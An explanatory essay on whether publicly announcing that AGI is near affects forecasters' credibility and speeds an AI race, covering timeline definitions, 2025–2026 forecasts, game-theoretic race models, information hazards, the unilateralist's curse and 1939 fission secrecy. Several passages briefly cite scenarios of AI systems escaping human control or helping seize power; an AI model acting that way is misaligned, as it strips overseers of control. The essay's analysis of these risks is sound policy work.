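# Announcing That AGI Is Near: Effects on Credibility and on the AI Race

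## What it means to announce that AGI is near, and why people disagree about doing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but many company heads, forecasters and safety advocates now say publicly that it may be only a few years away. Some mean this as a warning, some say it while raising money, and a few do both. Even people who agree that AGI would be dangerous disagree about whether saying so does any good. An announcement may get governments to prepare, but it may also get investors and rival states to speed up AGI development. If AGI hasn't arrived by the predicted year, people may ignore the next warning from those who made the prediction.

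### What counts as AGI

People disagree partly because they use the term "AGI" to mean different things. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the term dates from 1997, when it meant a general alternative to "expert systems", programs that followed formal rules and worked only in narrow fields. Companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s, and speakers have since used it for very different thresholds. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied it to $100 billion in profits. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the directors of that institute, a platform for essays on AGI, define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

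In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. On the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark's makers caution that even a full score would not prove AGI.

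A forecast of AGI means little unless the speaker says what would count as AGI. If the definition is loose, the speaker can claim at almost any time that AGI has arrived, and critics can keep denying it.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date when a stated AI milestone arrives, including some probability that it never does. The median year is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The modal year is the single most likely year. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which the forecaster sees a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival, so the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the milestone arrives between them.

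In AI timelines, the modal year usually falls before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. Similarly, a builder may think a job will most likely take five weeks but give only even odds of finishing within seven, because many things can delay the job and very few can speed it up.

A speaker who names one year leaves all of this out. "2030" might be a median, a mode or the earliest date worth worrying about, but a listener will probably take it as a deadline. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had this problem because of its title. People who hold the same view can also sound as if they disagree. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within three years can truthfully say either that it could come in three years or that it will probably take longer. Below, "short timelines" means the view that AGI is likely within roughly five years of the time of speaking.

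### Where public forecasts stood in late 2026

In Google DeepMind's podcast of 11 December 2025, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and put full AGI three to six years after it. The Decoder summarised these stages in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including the creation of new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg proposed a demanding test for minimal AGI, in which the system must pass all the typical tasks and teams of people with full access to its workings must then search for months without finding a weak point.

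Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's other prominent co-founder and its chair, uses a more demanding definition of AGI and still expects it soon. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test": train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, which Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, took to mean roughly 2028 or 2029. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), reported that his estimate had moved from "very likely" within five years in April to three to five years in June and two to three in October. Kanchwala noted that other outlets give different earlier figures, so those are less certain than the October estimate. In December 2025, Legg's schedule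 put full AGI, the closest match to what Hassabis means, between about 2031 and 2034. That is some years later than Hassabis's estimate, though Legg spoke ten months earlier.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position more sharply. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. A large part of the reason was progress in mathematics, where AI had gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argued that AI should make progress even more easily in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas an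 AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model and can find out by trying.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave that figure in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gave a runaway loop of this kind a 10–20% chance over the following three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

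These forecasts concern several different events. An agent that can do what most people can do, a system that outperforms every expert, and an economy that runs without human labour could arrive many years apart. A forecaster could consistently give the first a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and the last a median date of 2040.

### Who makes these announcements, and what they gain

Company heads have the most obvious interest in saying that AGI is near. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the promise of imminent AGI is central to the companies' pitch to investors, and that it makes their spending on computing power look unavoidable, since if one company does not build AGI, another will. Predicting a near date also attracts recruits and ministers' attention. These interests do not show that the date is wrong. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress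 wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical prediction) had all expected too little progress.

Independent forecasters have no AI model to sell, but they depend on their reputations. Predicting a striking date gains them readers and influence right away, and their reputations suffer only later if the prediction turns out to be bad.

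Safety advocates need a sense of urgency, because few legislators will work on a danger they think is decades away. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano added to that urgency in November 2026. He gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, and he called for a pause in frontier AI progress (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

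Critics of industry hype benefit when AGI looks distant, because that strengthens their case for attending to the harms of existing systems. In the AI Now Institute's view, people who warn about AGI and people who sell AI both reinforce the same picture of all-powerful machines, and the warnings feed the idea of an arms race with China. The institute cites a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Respondents were asked whether that method would work, not when AGI would arrive, and the survey predates the mathematical results that influenced Patel.

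### Four causal chains

Whether an announcement helps or harms depends on what happens afterward, not on the motives behind it. The arguments on both sides rely on four causal chains.

The argument that announcements fuel a race starts with a credible speaker saying that AGI is two or three years away. Investors who believe it expect enormous returns soon, and governments start to fear a rival's lead. Both put in money, and governments may also remove regulations. Developers then move faster and spend less on safety, because each fears that another will get there first. Whether belief in the announcements leads to more money and new policy is an empirical question. Records of investment and government decisions can help show whether the announcements influenced anyone, or whether the products would have attracted the same money anyway.

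The concern about credibility is that a speaker names a year for AGI, or listeners supply one, and the year passes without it. Listeners would then decide that the speaker, and everyone who sounded similar, was wrong about the danger as well as the date, and they would ignore later warnings, including the correct one. Most of the evidence on whether a missed date lowers trust and protective action (the cry-wolf effect) concerns storm warnings.

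People who favor announcing that AGI is near usually want to prompt public and political action. They expect that voters and legislators who hear the claim will treat AGI's risks as a problem for the current parliament rather than for later generations, and will demand or pass rules that make developers more careful. Hassabis made such an appeal, describing a "precious window before AGI arrives", as TechRadar reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. Survey experiments can test whether hearing a near date increases support for regulation.

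The preparation chain needs a much smaller audience. In it, officials, funders and researchers hear that they may have little time, so they begin slow work sooner, such as training people, building institutions and studying how to control advanced systems. More of that work is then ready when AGI comes. The DeepMind Institute introduces itself in these terms: "As we near AGI, we urgently need interdisciplinary thinking". Testing this chain would require observing whether people who hear a short timeline start slow projects earlier or drop them for quick ones.

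A single announcement can set off all four chains, and their relative importance depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in two years, there is little time for the credibility chain to take effect, and early preparation is very valuable. If it takes twenty, the loss of trust may do harm just when trust matters most. Whether people favour announcing their timelines therefore depends largely on what those timelines are. The racing chain can take effect whenever AGI arrives, because it requires only that investors and governments believe the announcement.

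### An early worry about credibility

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, cautioned in 2023 that warning about AI too early could damage the credibility of those who did it. Prominent scientists and company heads had just signed warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and political leaders were promising to look into it. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this success might have come too soon. He guessed that AI capable of such harm was more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty. In that case, he wrote, people in 2028 would have seen many benefits and ordinary harms from AI but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed just as the world entered the period of greatest danger.

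He thought the warnings might prove necessary and did not conclude that they had been a mistake. He advised advocates to say openly that the date is unknown and may well be more than a decade away, and then to explain that the subject is still urgent because AGI could arrive sooner, present choices have long consequences, and the problems need years of work. He also urged advocates to cooperate with researchers who study AI's present harms, and said that in five years those researchers might well look like the ones who had been right.

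One reader replied that even if transformative AI were decades away, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible to likely. Another reader worried that impressive systems that seemed harmless would make the public grateful for AI and impatient with those who had wanted to slow it down. So far, impressive AI has arrived faster than the first reply required, and the forecasts of late 2026 have moved closer. This weakens the worry about crying wolf but doesn't remove it, because the second reader also expected a run of useful and apparently safe systems.

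### The argument that timelines matter little for policy

In 2025, Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that protests and lobbies for a halt to frontier AI development, objected to timeline talk on other grounds. Elmore argued that the risk had clearly been too high and too close for at least two years. In Elmore's view, a pause makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten, so a new estimate rarely changes what an advocate should ask of a legislator, and a plan that changes with every forecast was too fragile to begin with. Elmore accepted that a good estimate can help with planning and outreach, but objected to how people used estimates. Elmore said some people gave up projects that would have been most useful around 2029 and spent months looking for quicker, worse ones, as if work counted only when they finished it before the median forecast year for AGI, even though half the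 probability by definition lies beyond that year. Elmore added that timeline talk frightened newcomers without teaching them what to do.

One critic answered that Elmore was describing people who already follow AI closely. Most people who will make the important decisions do not expect drastic change within the decade, and forecasts grounded in data have persuaded some of them, including people in government, to pay attention. Elmore replied that dates cause panic and lead the audience to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. The critic thought a specific date could equally shake people out of vague fatalism.

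Elmore's case is strong for a demand like a pause, which an advocate can defend at any date. It is weaker for the many policies that take time to work. An official needs some view of when AGI will come to choose well between a measure that takes effect next year and a better one that needs eight years.

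## How a belief that AGI is near could speed up a race, in theory

Researchers have studied the worry about racing mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models can show what a developer or a state would have to believe for going faster to make sense, and "AGI is near" is only one of the beliefs required. The models can't show that a forecast made anyone go faster.

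### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

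Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ, the maximum skill level, is larger. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so cutting corners rarely changes the winner when µ is large but often does when µ is small.

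When neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ from the cut. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it also loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/2e, where neither team wants to change its choice (a Nash equilibrium). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/2e, or zero once µ reaches 2e. When e and µ are both 1, each team gives up half its safety and the risk is 50%, although both would do better if neither cut anything.

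Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when teams know more. The table gives their two-team formulas, which hold while µ is small, and the risk at three settings. (For the 42%, µ is large enough that a longer formula applies.)

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 1 − µ/2e | 50% | 0% | 50% |
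| Only its own | 1 − 2µ/3(e + 1) | 67% | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 1 − µ/3e | 67% | 42% | 67% |

At every setting, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none if a rival is close behind. This is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. But at the lower enmity in the last column, the risk is smaller when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

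Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster too. With e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams with no information take full precautions, but with five such teams the risk is 60%.

The model doesn't include dates, but Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams in 2013 were close to its no-information case, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Teams would learn a good deal about both from a credible claim that known methods will reach AGI within three years. An announcement could therefore move teams out of the no-information case, which is the safest, even if it revealed nothing about any rival.

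### When disclosure lowers the risk

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead determines the outcome. By its formula, a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5, 73% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50. The 2013 model is the limiting case, where decisiveness is infinite.

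Disclosing capabilities then has two opposite effects. States compete less if they discover a wide gap, because the leader can take precautions without much risk of losing and the laggard has little hope of catching up, but they cut safety sharply if they discover they are nearly level. If luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the calming effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer than secrecy. If a small lead almost guarantees victory and the states are bitter enemies, public knowledge is more dangerous. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy at a decisiveness of 6. Higher decisiveness also tends to raise the risk whatever the states know about each other.

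A forecast of near AGI could speed up a race because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, states that expect rapid progress will probably also think the race is decisive. Early in a technology's development, nobody knows which efforts will succeed, so cutting corners gives little advantage. Later, when the remaining steps look clear, any gain in speed seems to matter. A speaker who persuades governments that AGI is two years away by a known route may also persuade them that the race has reached this later stage.

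Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk needlessly if the hype was unfounded. They gave the example of excitement over language models, contrasting it with a survey in which experts on average put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans by 2060. That example now looks weak, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it, because in their model states that correctly believe a race is decisive also cut safety. The weaker step is from believing AGI is near to believing the race is decisive, since AGI could be close while the order of finish still depended largely on luck.

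### Two states and a disaster worse than losing

In both models, a disaster is no worse than losing to the worst possible enemy. Most people who warn about AGI think a disaster would be far worse, and a small example shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has a 50% chance of getting the 100. If at least one state races, there is a probability p of a disaster, in which case each state loses 500 instead of receiving these payoffs.

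If a state expects its rival to hold back, its expected payoff is 50 from holding back too and 100(1 − p) − 500p from racing. Racing is better only if p is below 1/12, or about 8%.

| Probability of disaster (p) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 88 | −10 | 39 |
| 10% | 50 | 40 | −50 | −5 |
| 20% | 50 | −20 | −100 | −60 |

At 2%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. At 10% and 20%, they are in a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each does best to hold back if the other does.

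If a rival races, a state's best response is still to race too. The rival has already created the danger, so a state that holds back runs the same risk of disaster and gives up its chance of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a pessimistic argument from similar reasoning. It argues that because a catastrophe would hit both sides, it cancels out when each side compares its options, and each then decides based on fear that the other will get there first. In the two-state example, that conclusion follows only if each side expects the other to race.

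The more dangerous a state thinks racing is, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. At p = 10%, it should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. At p = 20%, it needs to be only 36% sure. Fear of the rival raises the trust required. If the payoff for losing the race is -100 instead of 0, the trust required at p = 10% rises from 82% to 90%, though the 1/12 threshold doesn't change.

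Both governments also have to take the danger seriously. If one puts p at 20% and the other at 2%, the second will race whatever the first does. If the first realises this, it does better by racing too.

A warning that AGI is near can therefore encourage either racing or restraint. Governments that believe only that AGI is near have a reason to race to build it first. If they also believe that it carries a serious chance of disaster, they have a reason to hold back, provided that each can trust the others to do the same.

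*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result, assuming a payoff of zero if nobody builds superintelligence. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that leaders may hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death, which would make them value winning far more. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

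### What a nearer date changes

Few of these models include time. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats near and distant "AI supremacy" as separate cases. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, gives AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. In every round, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Until AGI arrives, they collect ordinary returns from AI. When it arrives, the country that reaches it first gets a larger prize than the other, and both pay a shared cost if either of them accelerated.

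In the simplest version of this repeated game, each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. The incentive to abandon mutual restraint then depends on the product of two quantities. The first is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round divided by the chance that it doesn't. The second is the expected gain from a better chance of finishing first, minus the shared cost. Restraint holds if the product is smaller than the ordinary returns a country would give up by accelerating.

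Suppose the expected gain is 10 and the shared cost is 4, a difference of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint lasts if a country would lose more than about 0.7 per round in ordinary returns by accelerating. At a 50% chance, the loss must exceed 6, so a nearer AGI makes restraint much harder to sustain. If the shared cost is instead 16, the difference is −6, and a nearer AGI makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint then lasts even if accelerating earns a country up to about 0.7 more per round at a 10% chance, or up to 6 more at a 50% chance.

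Abraham and colleagues write that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but by their formula this is true only when the expected gain exceeds the shared cost. A short timeline strengthens whichever motive was already stronger, to race or to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, likewise concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

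An announcement may also change how confident states are that AGI is within reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. A state that pauses may still finish first, so in this model pausing can make sense even against a rival that races. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that each will join a rival's pause once it thinks losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause while the rival races only if it thinks losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad. If the uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

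Roussel and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, find that certainty encourages racing. The second finding is not independent support for the first, because both models use the same kind of formula for the contest, in which less uncertainty means more decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues also measure how much fear of catastrophe it would take to offset the extra confidence.

### From "AGI is near" to "we should race"

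People who accept that AGI is near can conclude that their country should race only if they also think that the winner will gain a lasting advantage, that racing adds little danger, and that the rival will not stop. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing in detail and then disputes it.

The strongest case for racing starts with the argument that if AI begins to accelerate its own development, a lead of a few months may grow until nobody can catch up. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow their work. Delay would also postpone cures and economic growth. They add that if China is going to build AGI whatever the United States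 does, American restraint leaves most of the danger in place and hands control to an authoritarian state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching AGI first would bring lasting dominance. A country with AGI might easily overpower one with today's AI, but not a rival one step behind. Rivals could stay close by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its outputs, and in 2025 AI companies could not reliably keep out well-resourced state hackers. A state that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that more powerful countries often fail to get what they want, as the United States did in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

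The best answer to these doubts is that a runaway feedback loop could turn a small lead into a large one before anyone had time to react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a loop would also make humans more likely to lose control of the leading system, and then no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason not to want the loop, but it doesn't show that a country that kept control of its system would fail to dominate. How much a country could gain by winning therefore depends on how likely the loop is, which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about, as described earlier.

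The belief that racing adds little danger is harder to defend. Solving alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend) would deal with only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. It would not by itself stop someone from using obedient AGI to seize power, nor would it avert a preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Those problems require laws, treaties and institutions, which nobody can speed up at will. Testing a system for danger is also of little use if its developer has too much to lose by stopping when a test finds danger.

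Critics of racing answer the claim that safety research depends on advanced systems by pointing out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. AI assistants might make up for some of the lost time by speeding up safety research, but competition would also push developers to use them to build stronger models. A short timeline cited as a reason to race is therefore also a reason to expect more danger, unless safety research speeds up as much as everything else.

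Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, a race raises both the risk of losing control of the AI and the risk of war between great powers. War becomes more likely because the rival has a strong reason to act before the leader finishes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

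Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede the most on the last belief, that the rival will not stop. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. But they argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that races gives its rival a reason to race too. In 2025 they thought no true race to AGI had begun, citing low government investment, researchers who moved between leading laboratories and countries, and the free release of many advanced models. That evidence goes out of date quickly because it depends on what state programmes are doing at the time.

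Their payoff tables show how much depends on this last belief. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about lasting dominance. Even then, a state does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the risks further. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the steps show that their case against racing depends on cooperation being achievable, which they think requires ways to verify compliance and penalties for violations.

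### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an announcement. They take the players' beliefs as given, so they can't be used to predict whether a forecast from a company head would change a government's mind, or whether a warning that AGI is dangerous would persuade the same people as a warning that it is near. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way, and they note that their model leaves out differing perceptions.

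The players in these models are usually two states, each assumed to have a single set of goals. Real governments contain agencies and parties that want different things, and Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may make short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. Companies also have rivals, often in the same country, and a firm may race for customers while its government has no plan to race.

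Also, in most of the models, safety only slows a developer down. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste might cause small accidents, which could turn the public against AI and make the hasty country lose its lead. In that case, some precautions would help a country win.

The payoffs are invented, and changing them can change the results considerably. In the two-state example, if a disaster means a loss of 50 instead of 500, the threshold for racing rises from about 8% to 33%. If it means a loss of 5,000, the threshold falls to 1%. Nobody has measured what payoffs officials in Washington or Beijing would assign.

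For understanding announcements, the models' most important omission is how funding could change. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the competitors and their budgets as fixed, and Armstrong and colleagues set the number of teams in advance. The 2013 model gives some idea of how new entrants could affect the risk, but it doesn't show whether an announcement would attract them.

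## Rules for what to publish about progress towards AGI

In the race models, what teams know affects how much risk they take, so anyone with inside knowledge of AI progress has to decide how much of it to make public. Physicists faced a similar decision about nuclear fission in 1939, and AI organisations have tried several publication rules since 2018.

### Forecasts, reasons and methods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), limited the term "information hazard" to harm from true information. A mistaken forecast that draws money into a race also does harm, but it falls outside his definition. Since nobody can yet tell which forecasts of AGI are true, a speaker has to consider the harm a forecast could do if it is true and if it is false.

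Several of Bostrom's categories fit AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb could guide a well-prepared team, and everyone else would learn from a working bomb that the attempt is worth making. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so discussing one shows an adversary where to look.

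Someone who says AGI is near may reveal a forecast, the reasons for it, or a usable method. Suppose a researcher announces a 50% chance of AGI by 2029. This is mainly an attention hazard, because it may persuade investors and ministers who have read about AI for years to act now, but it doesn't help anyone build AGI. If the researcher adds that a certain kind of training keeps getting better with more computing power, the announcement becomes an idea hazard, since rival developers learn which route works and can abandon the others. Publishing the code and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) creates a data hazard, because rivals can then skip most of the work.

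In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper on "scaling laws" showing that language models' errors fall smoothly as model size, training data and computing power increase. The paper included no model or code that a competitor could run, but it gave every developer with money a reason to build bigger models.

A forecast without supporting reasons gives rivals the least technical help, but it is also the least convincing. The most convincing reasons may be the ones that rivals most want to know. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by citing what finished systems can do instead of how their makers built them.

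### Why one publisher is enough

A result stays secret only if everyone who knows it keeps quiet. Suppose ten well-meaning researchers have found the same result, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three researchers it would be 27%, and with thirty, 96%.

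*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. If each of N people independently makes the mistake with probability p, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem, since the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

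Their remedy, the "principle of conformity", is that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could vote on whether to publish and accept the result. If the ten researchers decided by majority, six would have to be wrong at once for them to publish by mistake, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases. If they can't communicate, each can imagine such a vote, or publish only when doing so looks clearly good.

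Bostrom and colleagues also calculated how much extra caution is worthwhile. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1 and four people each act whenever their own estimate is above zero, at least one of them acts about half the time. If good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, the best threshold for four people is 1. By their formula, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful action to about 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

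These figures are correct only if people make their mistakes independently. Researchers who read the same papers and work for the same company often make the same mistakes. If all ten always judged alike, the chance of a wrong publication would be 10% with or without a vote.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that conformity might have stopped a lot of progress in the past. It would apparently have required Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that loyalty, punishment and the habit of deference already suppress most independent action, so a general rule against it would do more harm than good. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says people already widely understand the dangers there. One reader replied that past experience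 is a poor guide because some new inventions could end human history. Another suggested that people should think independently but act together. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse is not an inherent flaw of agents. Bostrom and colleagues would partly agree, since people in their model can largely avoid the curse if they allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic.

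The unilateralist's curse matters less for a bare forecast of AGI than for an unpublished method, because so many people have already given forecasts that another one adds little. The opposite problem can occur when a group issues a warning only if every member agrees. The most reluctant member then decides, and the group issues too few warnings.

### The fission secret of 1939 and 1940

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how physicists tried to keep fission research unpublished. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd had worried since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. When news of fission's discovery reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered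 "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. People who disagree about whether to announce short AGI timelines often differ in the same way.

On 2 February, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilárd recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if a chain reaction proved possible. By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons, and the French had published. Columbia held back its papers. Szilárd's friends then cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would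 delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share results privately.

Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy in principle and his team expected someone else to publish if they didn't, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news report had also convinced them that the main result was already out. As far as they knew, the plan came only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had proposed it. The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April. Their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Secrecy failed even though very few people had to be persuaded, since only the Paris and Columbia groups had been doing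 this kind of experiment.

Even people who favoured silence could change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat saw in 1939 that a chain reaction might lead to a bomb and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

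In 1940 the American physicists had more success in keeping results secret. Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing them down in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too. German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, but never got enough of it. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium.

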